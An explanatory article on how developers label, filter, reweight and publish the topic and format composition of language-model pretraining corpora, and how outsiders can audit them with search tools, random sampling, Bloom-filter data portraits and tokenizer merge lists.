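Secondary labels make the results harder to summarise. Essential-Web's pages have 14.1 million combinations of primary labels, or about 1,700 pages per combination. With secondary labels included, there are about 20 pages per combination and 1.2 billion combinations. That is too many to publish in a table, but a developer can add one column to an ordinary topic table, showing how often each topic is the secondary one. In the example, health would have 30% in the main column and politics would have 30% in the second. The main column would still add up to 100%, and readers would see that the corpus contained politics.

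The labels don't show how much of a page each topic takes up. Dividing every mixed page equally would give 15% health and 15% politics, each three points from the truth. Assigning two thirds to the primary topic would give 20% and 10%, which is slightly closer, but a developer would have to read a sample of pages to know which weights to use. If a page had three topics, one would still go uncounted.

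Hojel and colleagues don't report how well annotators agree on secondary labels. Since one shared label counts as agreement, two models that always gave the same primary label would have perfect agreement even if they chose their secondary labels at random. The classifier's score of 0.88 on WebOrganizer's formats is therefore very little evidence of how well it chooses secondary labels. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, which is more likely when annotators give two labels, but one shared label still counts as a match. With 24 equally common labels, two annotators guessing at random would agree on about 4% of pages if they gave one label each and about 16% if they gave two.

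They also devised a stricter score, which divides the number of labels two annotators share by the number of distinct labels they used between them. If one chose Tutorial and FAQ and the other chose FAQ and Product Page, the score would be one third instead of 1. They found that this version reduced some of the odd swings in kappa, but they left the results out because the choice of score hadn't changed any of their decisions. For anyone who wants to publish a column of secondary topics, those results would have been more useful than the ones they reported. Two separate figures would be better still, one for how often annotators agree that a page needs a second label and one for how often they choose the same one.

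The missing figures matter because Hojel and colleagues use secondary labels to select data. One of their mathematics filters accepts pages with mathematics as either the primary or the secondary subject, while another accepts only pages with mathematics as the primary subject. Their medical filter requires a medicine code and another code from medicine or the sciences. A page labelled only as medicine fails that filter, however good it is, so whether the annotator adds a second label can determine whether the page gets into the medical dataset.

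### Asking about each category separately

A multi-label classifier treats every category as its own yes-or-no question. It estimates the probability that a page is about health, then the probability that it is about politics, and so on. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the newsletter can score highly on both. In training, the usual penalty for a page is

loss = −Σ [y(k) × log q(k) + (1 − y(k)) × log(1 − q(k))]

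where y(k) is 1 if category k applies and 0 if it doesn't, and q(k) is the classifier's probability for that category. Take a classifier that gives the newsletter 0.9 for health, 0.9 for politics and 0.02 for each of the other 22 topics. Its penalty is about 0.66. If it had given 0.99 to health and 0.01 to politics, the penalty would have been 5.06, so training pushes it to notice the second topic.

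This method suits pages that fit no category, because they can get no labels. It also gives the best answer to questions such as "how many pages discuss politics at all?" The classifier can process a page once and decide on all 24 categories together, so running it needn't take much more compute. Training labels are harder to get, because somebody has to decide on all 24 categories for every page.

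People tend to leave labels out. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro, 2026) describes an earlier test on 807 websites from Curlie, a volunteer-built directory. Curlie had 836 labels for these sites, or about one each, while paid crowd workers gave them 2,088, or about 2.6 each. This suggests that volunteers who can add more labels often stop at one. It doesn't mean that the average page has 2.6 topics, because a whole website usually covers more subjects than a single page.

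Bozzolan and colleagues tried to fill in the missing labels by using the directory's subcategories and descriptions. They then labelled 150 of the sites by hand. The automatic labels matched the hand labels exactly on 57% of these sites and were correct but incomplete on another 31%. A classifier trained on incomplete labels learns to leave topics out, and a test based on them can count correct answers as mistakes. One classifier trained on the directory did much better against the crowd workers' labels than against the directory's own, probably because it gave some correct labels that the volunteers had omitted.

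Classifiers can also add too many labels. If a classifier always finds a page's real topic but has a 1% false-positive rate on each of the other 23, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. If every page in a corpus had exactly one topic, about a fifth would still appear to have a second. The developer could reduce these errors by raising the probability threshold for a label, but would then miss more real second topics. Every figure in the table depends on that threshold, so the developer has to publish it.

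### Labelling passages

A developer can directly measure how much of the text is about each topic by cutting pages into passages, labeling each passage and adding up the tokens for each topic. None of the other methods measures these proportions directly. If each passage in the 300 mixed pages has one topic and the classifier labels it correctly, the result is the true 18% health and 12% politics.

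Labeling passages also takes more computation than labeling whole pages. Essential-Web's pages average about 1,000 tokens, so dividing them into 100-token passages would produce roughly 240 billion passages from 23.6 billion pages. The classifier would process about the same amount of text but produce ten times as many labels. It would process more text if each passage came with some of the surrounding text.

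That surrounding text is often necessary. "Nothing to eat after midnight" could come from a hospital's instructions, a guide to religious fasting or a diet plan. Formats are even harder to identify from a single passage, because they depend on the style, purpose and origin of the whole page. One answer from an FAQ looks like ordinary advice, and a paragraph of a memoir could pass for a personal blog. A developer could give the classifier the page's title and address along with each passage, but it would still make sense to label most formats by page. The exceptions are pages made of distinct blocks, such as the book page with its excerpts, reviews and shopping link.

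Splitting a page into passages doesn't help when its topics are mixed throughout. In an argument about compulsory vaccination, each passage is about both health and politics, however short. The same is true of the opinionated travel diary. A developer would need a boundary rule or a second label for these passages, just as for a whole page.

### When one label is enough

A single label per page is convenient for setting a training mix because each page has to go into one group. If the newsletter belonged to both the health group and the politics group, a developer who wanted twice as much health and half as much politics would have conflicting instructions for it. Single labels are also adequate for a rough picture of the largest categories, particularly in a corpus of short pages that mostly cover one subject.

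A developer can estimate the worst error that mixed pages could cause. If m is the share of the corpus's text that is on mixed pages, and d is the average share of that text that belongs to each page's main topic, then

text counted under the wrong topic = m × (1 − d)

In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12% of the corpus. If only 10% of the text were on mixed pages, and their main topics took up 70% of that text, the figure would be 3%. Mixing could then make any topic's share wrong by at most three percentage points. If the reported health share were 6.5%, the true share would be between 3.5% and 9.5%, and probably much nearer the middle, because the misplaced text would be spread over many topics and some of the errors would cancel.

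The same three points would make a reported share of 1% almost useless as evidence that a topic was rare. A developer therefore shouldn't use single labels alone to claim that a corpus contains little or nothing about a subject, especially one that tends to come up in passing. Checking this by labelling the passages of about 2,000 random pages would take little work. If the pages were of similar length and the labels were right, the sample would estimate a share of around 6.5% to within about one percentage point. The developer could publish the result beside the single-label figure for the whole corpus.

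## Reading a composition table

In the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, personal blogs make up 22.9% of the text, product pages 11.5%, and pages about science and technology 4.1%. The percentages are shares of tokens, so a model trained on the corpus would get more than a fifth of its text from people writing about their own experiences and opinions. News articles, academic writing and knowledge articles (the format that includes Wikipedia) together make up 15.3%.

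Each page has one topic and one format, so readers can add up rows within either list. For example, product pages, organisations' news and organisations' "about" pages add up to 16.6%, so about a sixth of the corpus is organisations presenting themselves or what they offer. Adding a topic's share to a format's share would count some text twice, because a scientist's blog is part of both the 22.9% and the 4.1%.

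To know how much text about a subject a model was trained on, readers need the size of the corpus as well as the subject's share, because a small share can still be a lot of text. Science and technology makes up 4.1% of this 200-billion-token corpus, or 8.2 billion tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same share would be 615 billion tokens, about three times the size of the entire smaller corpus.

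These figures were measured before quality filtering and mixing, so they give a fair idea of what cleaned web text contains, but not of what a particular chatbot learned from. Small gaps between rows mean little, since classifier errors could easily account for the difference between entertainment at 8.1% and politics at 7.9%.

### What quality filters do to the mix

Wettig and colleagues also measured how two quality filters change these shares. They scored every page in the corpus with FineWeb-Edu's filter, which rates educational value, and with DCLM's, which favours text resembling answers to instructions and popular explanations on Reddit. For each filter, they kept the highest-scoring pages, about 30 billion tokens or 15% of the corpus, and calculated the shares again.

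| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu's filter | DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
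| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter greatly increased the shares of science, health and reference material, and roughly quadrupled the share of history, to 9.0%. It cut entertainment and games to about a fifth of their former shares. DCLM's filter doubled the share of science and technology, but it also left more politics, games, fiction and online discussion. The increase in discussion may reflect the text the filter was trained to select, which is mostly conversations with GPT-4. Both filters removed most product pages.

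A filter can only remove pages, so a topic's share rises when it loses less than the average. The fraction of a topic's text that survives is

fraction kept = (share after ÷ share before) × (size after ÷ size before)

The fraction of science and technology text that FineWeb-Edu's filter kept is (15.8 ÷ 4.1) × (30 ÷ 200), or about 0.58. The filter therefore discarded about 42% of this text while nearly quadrupling the topic's share. It kept only 3% of the entertainment text. DCLM's filter slightly raised entertainment's share but still discarded about 84% of the entertainment text.

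A table with separate totals for topics and formats can't show how much of one kind of page a filter kept. By the same calculation, FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about a third of all health text but only about 12% of customer support, which is the format of the hospital's guide to preparing for an operation. The guide belongs to both groups, so a reader would need the before-and-after figures for health pages in the customer support format to know what share of such guides the filter kept.

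These results also depend on the 15% cut-off. The published FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so its mix of topics could differ from the one in the table.

### Whose pages the filters remove

Two corpora can have the same topics and very different authors. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied how filters affect whose writing stays in a corpus, using the "about" pages where website owners describe themselves. They found 10.3 million websites with such a page in Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. From each description they worked out the site's subject, whether an individual or an organisation ran it and, where possible, the owner's occupation and country. They then took another page at random from each site and ran it through ten filters that developers had used for models such as GPT-3 and the first Llama. Six were quality filters and four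 were English-language filters.

Lucy and colleagues tested a quality filter designed to favour pages like those Reddit users link to. When they kept the top-scoring 10% of all pages, they kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, whereas a filter that ignored subject matter would have kept about 10% from every kind of site. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring 10%, they lost 20% of pages from property sites and 31% of pages from home inspectors' sites. A filter based on Wikipedia favoured universities and research, and removed 22% of pages from cleaning and similar services. They concluded that some quality filters act partly as topic filters, which is consistent with what Wettig and colleagues later found with the FineWeb-Edu filter.

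Nearly all the filters Lucy and colleagues tested removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even among sites on the same subject. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. The organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The score-based quality filters also removed more pages by people in less prestigious occupations, though this effect was small.

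A table of topics cannot show that one of the English filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the pages did contain paragraphs in another language, but the filters also misclassified English text as non-English, for instance when it contained many names of people, places or products. Pages from Asia still got the lowest scores when Lucy and colleagues compared sites on similar subjects.

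The study's findings on quality filters are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since adopted other filters. The study also tested each filter alone, while developers apply several in a row. Its findings on language are less dated, because the developers of *Olmo 3* still identified English pages with fastText, one of the four programs that Lucy and colleagues tested.

### Does changing the mix change the model?

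Wettig and colleagues tested whether a different mix of topics and formats would produce a better model. They first trained 512 very small models of 50 million parameters, each on a billion tokens with a different random mix of topics. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to questions from MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, where the correct answer is the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted these results from the topic mix, and used it to search for the best mix. Finally, they repeated the process for formats.

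To combine the two answers, they multiplied them:

target share of a pair = topic's target share × format's target share

The search produced recommended shares of 10.9% for Home & Hobbies and 20.3% for tutorials, so the target for home and hobby tutorials was their product, 2.2%. If topic and format were unrelated, these tutorials would make up only about 0.2% of the original corpus. Where a topic-format pair had too few pages to meet its target, the researchers used all of them and took more pages from the other pairs.

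They then trained larger models, with about 1.4 billion parameters, on 29 billion tokens each. They tested these models on nine sets of questions, seven of which had not been used to choose the mix.

| Training text | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 51.6% |
| Topics reweighted | 53.7% |
| Formats reweighted | 53.4% |
| Topics and formats reweighted | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2% |
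| FineWeb-Edu's filter, with both reweighted | 56.2% |
| DCLM's filter | 55.1% |
| DCLM's filter, with both reweighted | 56.1% |

Reweighting topics and formats together raised the average score by three points, slightly more than FineWeb-Edu's filter did. Combining reweighting with either filter worked better still, so neither method fully replaces the other. The score on an easier set of science questions rose from 62.2% to 69.7%, while the score on questions about social situations fell slightly. MMLU rose from 30.3% to 32.7%, but guessing would score 25%, so all of these models did only modestly better than guessing on the subjects it covers.

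No topic mix was best for every benchmark. The mix selected for MMLU was 26.3% science and technology, while the one selected for HellaSwag was 2.3%, less than in the original corpus. Optimizing the topic mix only for MMLU raised the MMLU score by two points but lowered the HellaSwag score by almost five. A composition table is therefore more useful for guessing what a model will be relatively good or bad at than for judging whether its training data was good overall.

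FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, improved the average score but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%. A reader of the before-and-after figures might have suspected the drop, because the filter halved the share of home and hobby pages, which the search had found especially useful for HellaSwag. When Wettig and colleagues kept the filter but changed the mix, the HellaSwag score rose to 62.5%.

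### Same table, different model

A filter helps partly by changing the mix of topics and formats, and partly by choosing better pages within each topic and format. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues measured the proportions of topics and formats that each filter left, then drew random pages from the original corpus to match them.

| | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 51.6% | 51.6% |
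| Random pages in the filter's proportions | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Pages chosen by the filter | 54.2% | 55.1% |
| Share of the gain from the mix alone | 84% | 35% |

Most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter came from the kinds of pages it kept. DCLM's filter helped mainly by selecting particular pages within each kind. Those pages may have had fewer spelling mistakes or factual errors, which the labels don't record. Two corpora with the proportions left by DCLM's filter would have the same composition table, but the models trained on them differed by 2.3 points. That is about as much as the 2.2 points gained by copying FineWeb-Edu's mix.

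The percentages look more precise than they are, because they come from small differences between scores. If the 53.8% were half a point too high or too low, the 84% could be anything from 65% to over 100%. The same error would put the DCLM figure between about 20% and 49%. The filters would still differ, but it's safer to remember the results as "most" and "less than half".

Even FineWeb-Edu's filter had effects that its mix doesn't capture. Wettig and colleagues measured the models' perplexity on ordinary text from the original corpus, where lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity was 12.1 after training on the original corpus, 14.7 after training on the filter's choices, and 12.9 after training on data that copied the filter's mix. The mix therefore accounted for most of the gain on the tests but less than a third of the increase in perplexity.

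Experiments with mathematics lead to a similar conclusion. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports tests on a 2.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 320 billion tokens of general web text. The researchers trained each copy of the model on another 80 billion tokens from a different dataset, then tested the copies on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

| Further training text | Size of dataset | Score on GSM8K |
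|---|---|---|
| General web pages (DCLM-Baseline) | 3.6 trillion tokens | 4.8% |
| Mathematics pages from MegaMath | 30 billion | 9.8% |
| Mathematics pages from OpenWebMath | 12 billion | 14.6% |
| Mathematics pages chosen with Essential-Web's labels | 29 billion | 21.3% |
| Mathematics pages from FineMath | 32 billion | 26.4% |

Every mathematics dataset beat general web pages, so subject matter affects a model's ability. But FineMath's score was more than two and a half times MegaMath's, even though the two are about the same size and a table of topics would describe both as almost entirely mathematics. The difference must come from which pages each project chose and how it extracted them. The researchers who used Essential-Web's labels also selected for reasoning and technical correctness, so their set didn't test the effect of topic alone either.

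A share of almost zero is probably more informative than the difference between two moderate shares. A model trained on almost no mathematics is unlikely to be good at it. But if one corpus has 4% mathematics and another has 6%, the quality of the mathematics pages could easily matter more than the extra two percentage points.

### Whether the findings hold for larger models

Wettig and colleagues warn that their recommended mixes come from relatively few small models and may not suit larger ones. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested the concern about size while developing the mixing method for Olmo 3. They trained models of different sizes on the same mixes and compared how the mixes ranked at small sizes and at one billion parameters. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was about 0.90 for 30-million-parameter models and 0.73 for one-million-parameter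 models. The 50-million-parameter models that Wettig and colleagues used were therefore probably large enough to choose a mix for their final models.

Chen and colleagues also used more text, training their one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They divided the data into 64 groups, including web topics, programming languages and topics of academic PDFs. Their best mixes improved the models' predictions of correct answers by about 12% compared with using each group in proportion to its size. One model matched the final result of that proportional baseline in about a third of the training steps. These gains come from balancing code and papers as well as web topics, so they don't measure the value of topic labels alone.

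The Olmo 3 developers tested web topics separately, using one-billion-parameter models. Raising the shares of science and software development improved the average result, but results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. The developers also designed separate mixes for mathematics, coding and general questions. Each mix did best on the tests it was designed for, and all three beat the original proportions on every group of tests.

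Reweighting has therefore worked repeatedly at this size, although some of the same researchers worked on all three projects. The evidence for bigger models is weaker. The step from 30 million parameters to one billion is proportionally about as large as the step from one billion to the 32 billion of the largest Olmo 3 model. To measure the effect directly at that size, the developers would have had to train a second model on the original proportions for about six more weeks on up to 1,024 GPUs. The finished model did well against other fully open ones, but many things besides the mix of topics could explain that.

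A large model also needs so much text that the best mix may be unavailable. Chen and colleagues handle this with a limit on repetition:

largest possible share = k × N ÷ R

Here N is the number of tokens available on a topic, R is the total number of training tokens, and k is the average number of times the developer is willing to repeat a page. If a developer has 200 billion tokens about software development, wants to train on 6 trillion and sets k at 4, that topic can't exceed about 13% of the mix. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit, the share of software development grew and the share of literature shrank. They suggest that literature had partly been making up for a shortage of more useful text. A large share in a final training mix may therefore reflect what the developer could get as much as what it wanted.

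### How developers publish their labels

Wettig and colleagues released their classifiers and labelled corpus, and the Olmo 3 developers released their classifier and data. The Olmo 3 developers sorted 108 million academic PDFs into the same topics as their web pages, but they didn't sort pages by format. *Olmo 3* also presents its topic shares in a chart, which makes them hard to reuse.

The chart also needs careful reading because the developers chose the topic shares using DCLM-Baseline. Their own web pages weren't ready yet, so they assumed that these shares would suit the final collection. That was reasonable, since both collections came from Common Crawl, but a mix that suits one corpus may not suit another. *Olmix* also gives token counts for each topic and lists all its recommended mixes, though these describe the data in its experiments.

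Essential AI published the labels for every document in Essential-Web, so outsiders can make their own tables for any combination of topic and page type. The labels are much more flexible than a chart, but readers have to do the counting themselves.

### What the table leaves out

A composition table doesn't show whether the text is true. A developer could use a label like Essential-Web's for technical correctness to split the health row into more and less reliable text, but readers would need to know how often the label was wrong.

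The table also doesn't show who owns the text or whether they agreed to its use. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would be glad if a filter removed their pages, because they never consented to AI training.

Personal data can be present in any row. The Olmo 3 developers used a language model to check their PDFs for sensitive details about people and to identify each document's type. The type mattered because a person's name and employer are harmless on a conference paper but not on a bank statement. The developers removed 4.9% of the documents this way before assigning any topics. If those documents had been spread evenly across topics, removing them would not have changed the final table.

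Duplication can be just as hard to see. If a developer accidentally included every page three times, every share would stay the same. This is a realistic concern, because exact copies made up 67% of the Olmo 3 web pages that had passed the first filters. If a developer deliberately repeats some topics more than others, the shares do change, but a reader still can't tell whether a 10% share consists of many different pages or fewer pages repeated several times. To show this, the developer would have to publish the number of distinct tokens beside the total.

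The politics row also doesn't show which views the pages express. DCLM's filter raised the share of politics from 7.9% to 12.4%, and the extra pages could favour any party, country or side of an argument. Lucy and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a problem in practice, since filters can favour some regions and kinds of author over others within the same subject. Checking for political bias would require sampling the political pages and studying them separately.

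Finally, some subjects are spread over many rows. For example, AI safety researchers are interested in text in which AI systems deceive or harm people. WebOrganizer's rules would probably divide that text up like this.

| Text | Likely topic | Likely format |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper on deceptive behaviour in chatbots | Science & Technology | Academic Writing |
| A news report on a bill to restrict AI | Politics | News Article |
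| A fan's review of a film about a murderous robot | Entertainment | User Review |
| An online argument about whether AI will destroy humanity | Science & Technology | Comment Section |
| An essay on whether a machine could be evil | Literature, which includes philosophy | Nonfiction Writing |

The concern is that a model might learn from such text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. A composition table doesn't help test this. Suppose these stories and arguments made up 0.1% of a corpus and were spread evenly over five topics. Doubling them would raise each topic's share by about 0.02 percentage points, a change that rounding would usually hide. To find out whether the text has this effect, researchers have to search for it directly, train otherwise similar models on different amounts of it, and compare how the models behave.

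## How outsiders can check what a corpus contains

A composition table is the developer's own account, and how much of it outsiders can check depends on what the developer lets them see. They can recalculate every figure if they have the whole corpus, but can check very little if they have only the finished model or its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

### Relabelling a public corpus

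Anyone who can download a corpus can reproduce the developer's table of topic and format shares. The quickest way is to run the developer's own classifier on the same files, which should give almost identical shares. If it doesn't, the developer may have counted documents instead of tokens, left out some files or described an earlier version of the corpus.

A check that reuses the developer's classifier repeats any mistakes the classifier makes. To find those mistakes, an outsider has to label a random sample independently, using the developer's written definitions, and compare the results with the classifier's labels. Outsiders can do both checks on the corpora labelled by Wettig and colleagues and by the Olmo 3 developers.

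Neither check proves that a particular model learned from those files. Repeating the training and getting the same model would be strong evidence, but for a large model, doing so costs about as much as building the original.

### Searching a public corpus

Search is useful for subjects that a table spreads over many rows, such as stories about AI systems that deceive people. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit for counting and searching. To count items such as email addresses, the toolkit splits the corpus into chunks, counts the items in each chunk and adds up the results. To search, it uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book.

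"What's In My Big Data?" analyzed ten corpora. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the first Llama model's training data, were duplicates. The most common was a nearly empty entry from a database of plant names, with about 214,000 copies. A table of topics would probably have counted every copy as science. The paper also estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses. Of 100 matches checked by hand, 99 were real addresses.

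The code for the WIMBD toolkit was still available in mid-2026. The published results cover only corpora from 2023 or earlier, so somebody would have to run the analyses on newer ones.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine of the same name that counts exact phrases of any length. The engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the eight-word corpus "no food after midnight no food before surgery", the sorted positions are as follows.

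| Position in the text | Text from there on |
|---|---|
| 3 | after midnight no food before surgery |
| 7 | before surgery |
| 2 | food after midnight no food before surgery |
| 6 | food before surgery |
| 4 | midnight no food before surgery |
| 1 | no food after midnight no food before surgery |
| 5 | no food before surgery |
| 8 | surgery |

Every occurrence of a phrase is now in one block. To count "no food", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with the phrase, and their positions give a count of two. It can find each end of the block by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. A list of 1.4 trillion positions takes about 41 halvings, and infini-gram can count a phrase in a corpus of that size in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

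Liu and colleagues used it to measure how much ordinary text repeats earlier text. They took documents from a held-out part of the Pile and, for each token, found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurred in the Pile's training set. For half the tokens, that run was at least six tokens long. The token that most often followed the run in the training set matched the actual next token 47% of the time. A short exact match between two texts is therefore very weak evidence that one came from the other.

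In mid-2026, infini-gram's query guide, *API Endpoint*, listed DCLM-Baseline and the full training data of OLMo 2, but not of Olmo 3. According to the guide, when a search combines two common terms, the program checks only a random subset of the matches, so a search for "birds AND oil" could return zero even if many documents contain both.

A related program handles larger collections by compressing the index to 44% of the size of the text, but its searches take seconds instead of milliseconds. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used it to look for test questions in training data. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the corpus. In DCLM-Baseline, 27.7% of 1,000 questions from MMLU, the test of academic and professional subjects, were dirty. Models trained on that corpus may therefore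 get some answers right from memory, which its topic shares would not reveal. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the program also covered seven Common Crawl archives from January to July 2025.

OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer and looks for the same words in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it on infini-gram for the Allen Institute's models. It works in five steps:

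1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, ignoring any stretch that is part of a longer match.
2. Keep the stretches made of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and snippets from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the whole conversation.

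In a test on 98 conversations, the search through 4.6 trillion tokens took about 4.5 seconds per answer. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3, so that document is often related to the answer, but not always closely.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, or that the answer is true. OLMoTrace also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on copied code with renamed variables. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OLMoTrace worked with Olmo 3 when that model came out in November 2025, so the tool is still fairly current.

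None of these programs measures how much of a corpus is about a given topic, because a page can mention a vaccine only in passing, and a page about health may contain none of the words someone searches for.

### Testing a claimed share with a random sample

An auditor doesn't need the whole corpus to test a topic's share. Suppose a developer says that 2% of its documents are about religion, and the auditor wants to measure the share to within 0.2 percentage points. The number of documents to draw is

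n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

where p is the expected share and e is the margin of error, both written as decimals. The 1.96 is there because about 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Here the sum is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.002², or about 18,800 documents.

The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. If the documents are chosen at random, a sample of 18,800 works as well for 20 billion documents as for 20 million.

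| Claimed share | Margin of error | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 22.9% | 1 percentage point | 6,800 |
| 6.5% | 0.5 points | 9,300 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 3,000 |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 18,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 96,000 |

If the 2% claim is right, a sample of 18,800 documents should contain about 376 on religion, and 95% of samples that size would contain between 338 and 414. A count of 470 would be strong evidence against the claim. But if the true share were 2.2%, the count would still fall within that range about half the time, and the auditor would then miss the error. To catch it 80% of the time, the auditor would need to sample about 40,000 documents.

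An auditor who tests all 24 topics will probably find an apparent error even if every figure is right, because about one row in 20 will fall outside its range by chance. The auditor can widen the ranges enough to prevent this, but will then need about 46,000 documents to keep the 0.2-point margin for the religion row.

The formula works only for a random sample, so the auditor can't use the first 18,800 documents in a file. To estimate token shares, the auditor can pick random token positions and label the document at each one. This selects documents in proportion to their length.

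The documents also have to come from the text the model trained on, not from the pool before mixing. If the developer repeated some pages seven times, those pages should be seven times as likely to be sampled.

Labelling errors add uncertainty beyond the margin of error, and a larger sample doesn't reduce them. With the error rates in the earlier religion example, a classifier would report 2.8% for a true share of 2%, and the auditor would wrongly reject a correct claim. People could label the sample instead, but at 30 seconds a document, 18,800 documents would take one person about 157 hours, or four working weeks. Some documents would also need a second reader, because people disagree about borderline pages.

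### Checking a corpus in confidence

A developer that won't publish its corpus could let an auditor examine it privately. The auditor could work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, label a random sample and take away only the totals. Or the auditor could write a labelling program for the developer to run. A team studying what OpenAI's GPT models had memorised relied on a simple version of this when it asked the models' developers to search the training data, according to *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023).

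This kind of access would answer several objections to publishing a corpus. Rivals wouldn't get the text or the list of websites, and patients' names wouldn't be published. A developer that considers its topic shares secret could have the auditor confirm only the rounded figures. However, the public would have to trust the auditor, and an auditor whom the developer picks and pays has a reason not to find fault.

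The auditor also has to make sure that the developer doesn't swap out embarrassing documents. One safeguard is for the developer to hand over a cryptographic hash of the corpus before the auditor chooses which documents to see. The hash is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them, so the auditor could detect a swap. The developer could still have prepared a false corpus in advance, so the auditor would want to compare the files with the records of the training run.

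None of the 41 releases in the October 2026 audit met its criterion for external data access. Even the 14 fully open ones failed, so the criterion evidently requires more than a public download. Islam and Zaman stress that a score of zero means only that a developer's documents didn't meet the requirement. Some companies may have private arrangements that they don't describe.

### Checking for a particular text

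A hospital may only want to know whether a corpus contains its guide to preparing for surgery. Marone and Van Durme propose that developers publish a "data portrait", a small file that lets people check this without seeing the corpus.

Their version uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. A program cuts the corpus into 50-character pieces, calculates several positions in the row for each piece, and sets the bits there to 1. To test a new piece of text, someone calculates its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the piece is not among those stored. If they are all 1, it probably is, although other pieces may have set the same bits by coincidence.

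For the Pile, the filter takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% as much as the text. About one piece in 1,000 matches by coincidence. A 1,000-character guide contains 951 overlapping 50-character pieces, so about one of them would match even if the guide weren't in the corpus. The program therefore looks for chains of matches exactly 50 characters apart. A chain of just two would occur by coincidence in fewer than one in 1,000 guides of that length.

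The stored pieces don't overlap, so a short quotation could span two of them and go unnoticed. Any passage of at least 99 characters copied exactly from the corpus must contain one complete piece, but a lightly edited copy may not match at all. With this method, Marone and Van Durme found that the Pile contained a complete document from a 2020 English–Inuktitut translation test.

A developer could publish such a filter for a secret corpus but leave out the texts it didn't want people to find. The filter also doesn't show how much of the corpus each topic makes up. If someone tested 10,000 medical articles and found 6,000 of them, they would know the corpus contained 60% of that collection, but not whether health made up 1% of the corpus or 20%.

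### What a tokenizer reveals

Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, even when they publish nothing about their data. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the mix of text a tokenizer was trained on.

Most tokenizers are made with byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. Then it counts again and merges the next most common pair, repeating this thousands of times. The tokenizer includes the list of merges in order. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which is rare in prose but common at the end of a line of code, so the sample must have contained a good deal of code.

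Suppose the first three merges of a tokenizer trained on English and code were "th", "se" and "in".

| Pair | Times per 1,000 characters of English | Times per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 6 |
| s + e | 10 | 18 |
| i + n | 20 | 8 |

Let a be the share of code. In the mixture, "th" occurs 30 − 24a times per 1,000 characters, "se" occurs 10 + 8a times and "in" occurs 20 − 12a times. Since "th" came before "se", 30 − 24a must be at least 10 + 8a, so a is at most 62.5%. Since "se" came before "in", 10 + 8a must be at least 20 − 12a, so a is at least 50%. The order of just three merges narrows the share of code to between 50% and 62.5%.

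Hayase and colleagues do the same with thousands of merges and up to 116 kinds of text. At each step t, the pair that the tokenizer merged must have been at least as common as every other pair p:

Σ aᵢ × cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ aᵢ × cᵢ(p)

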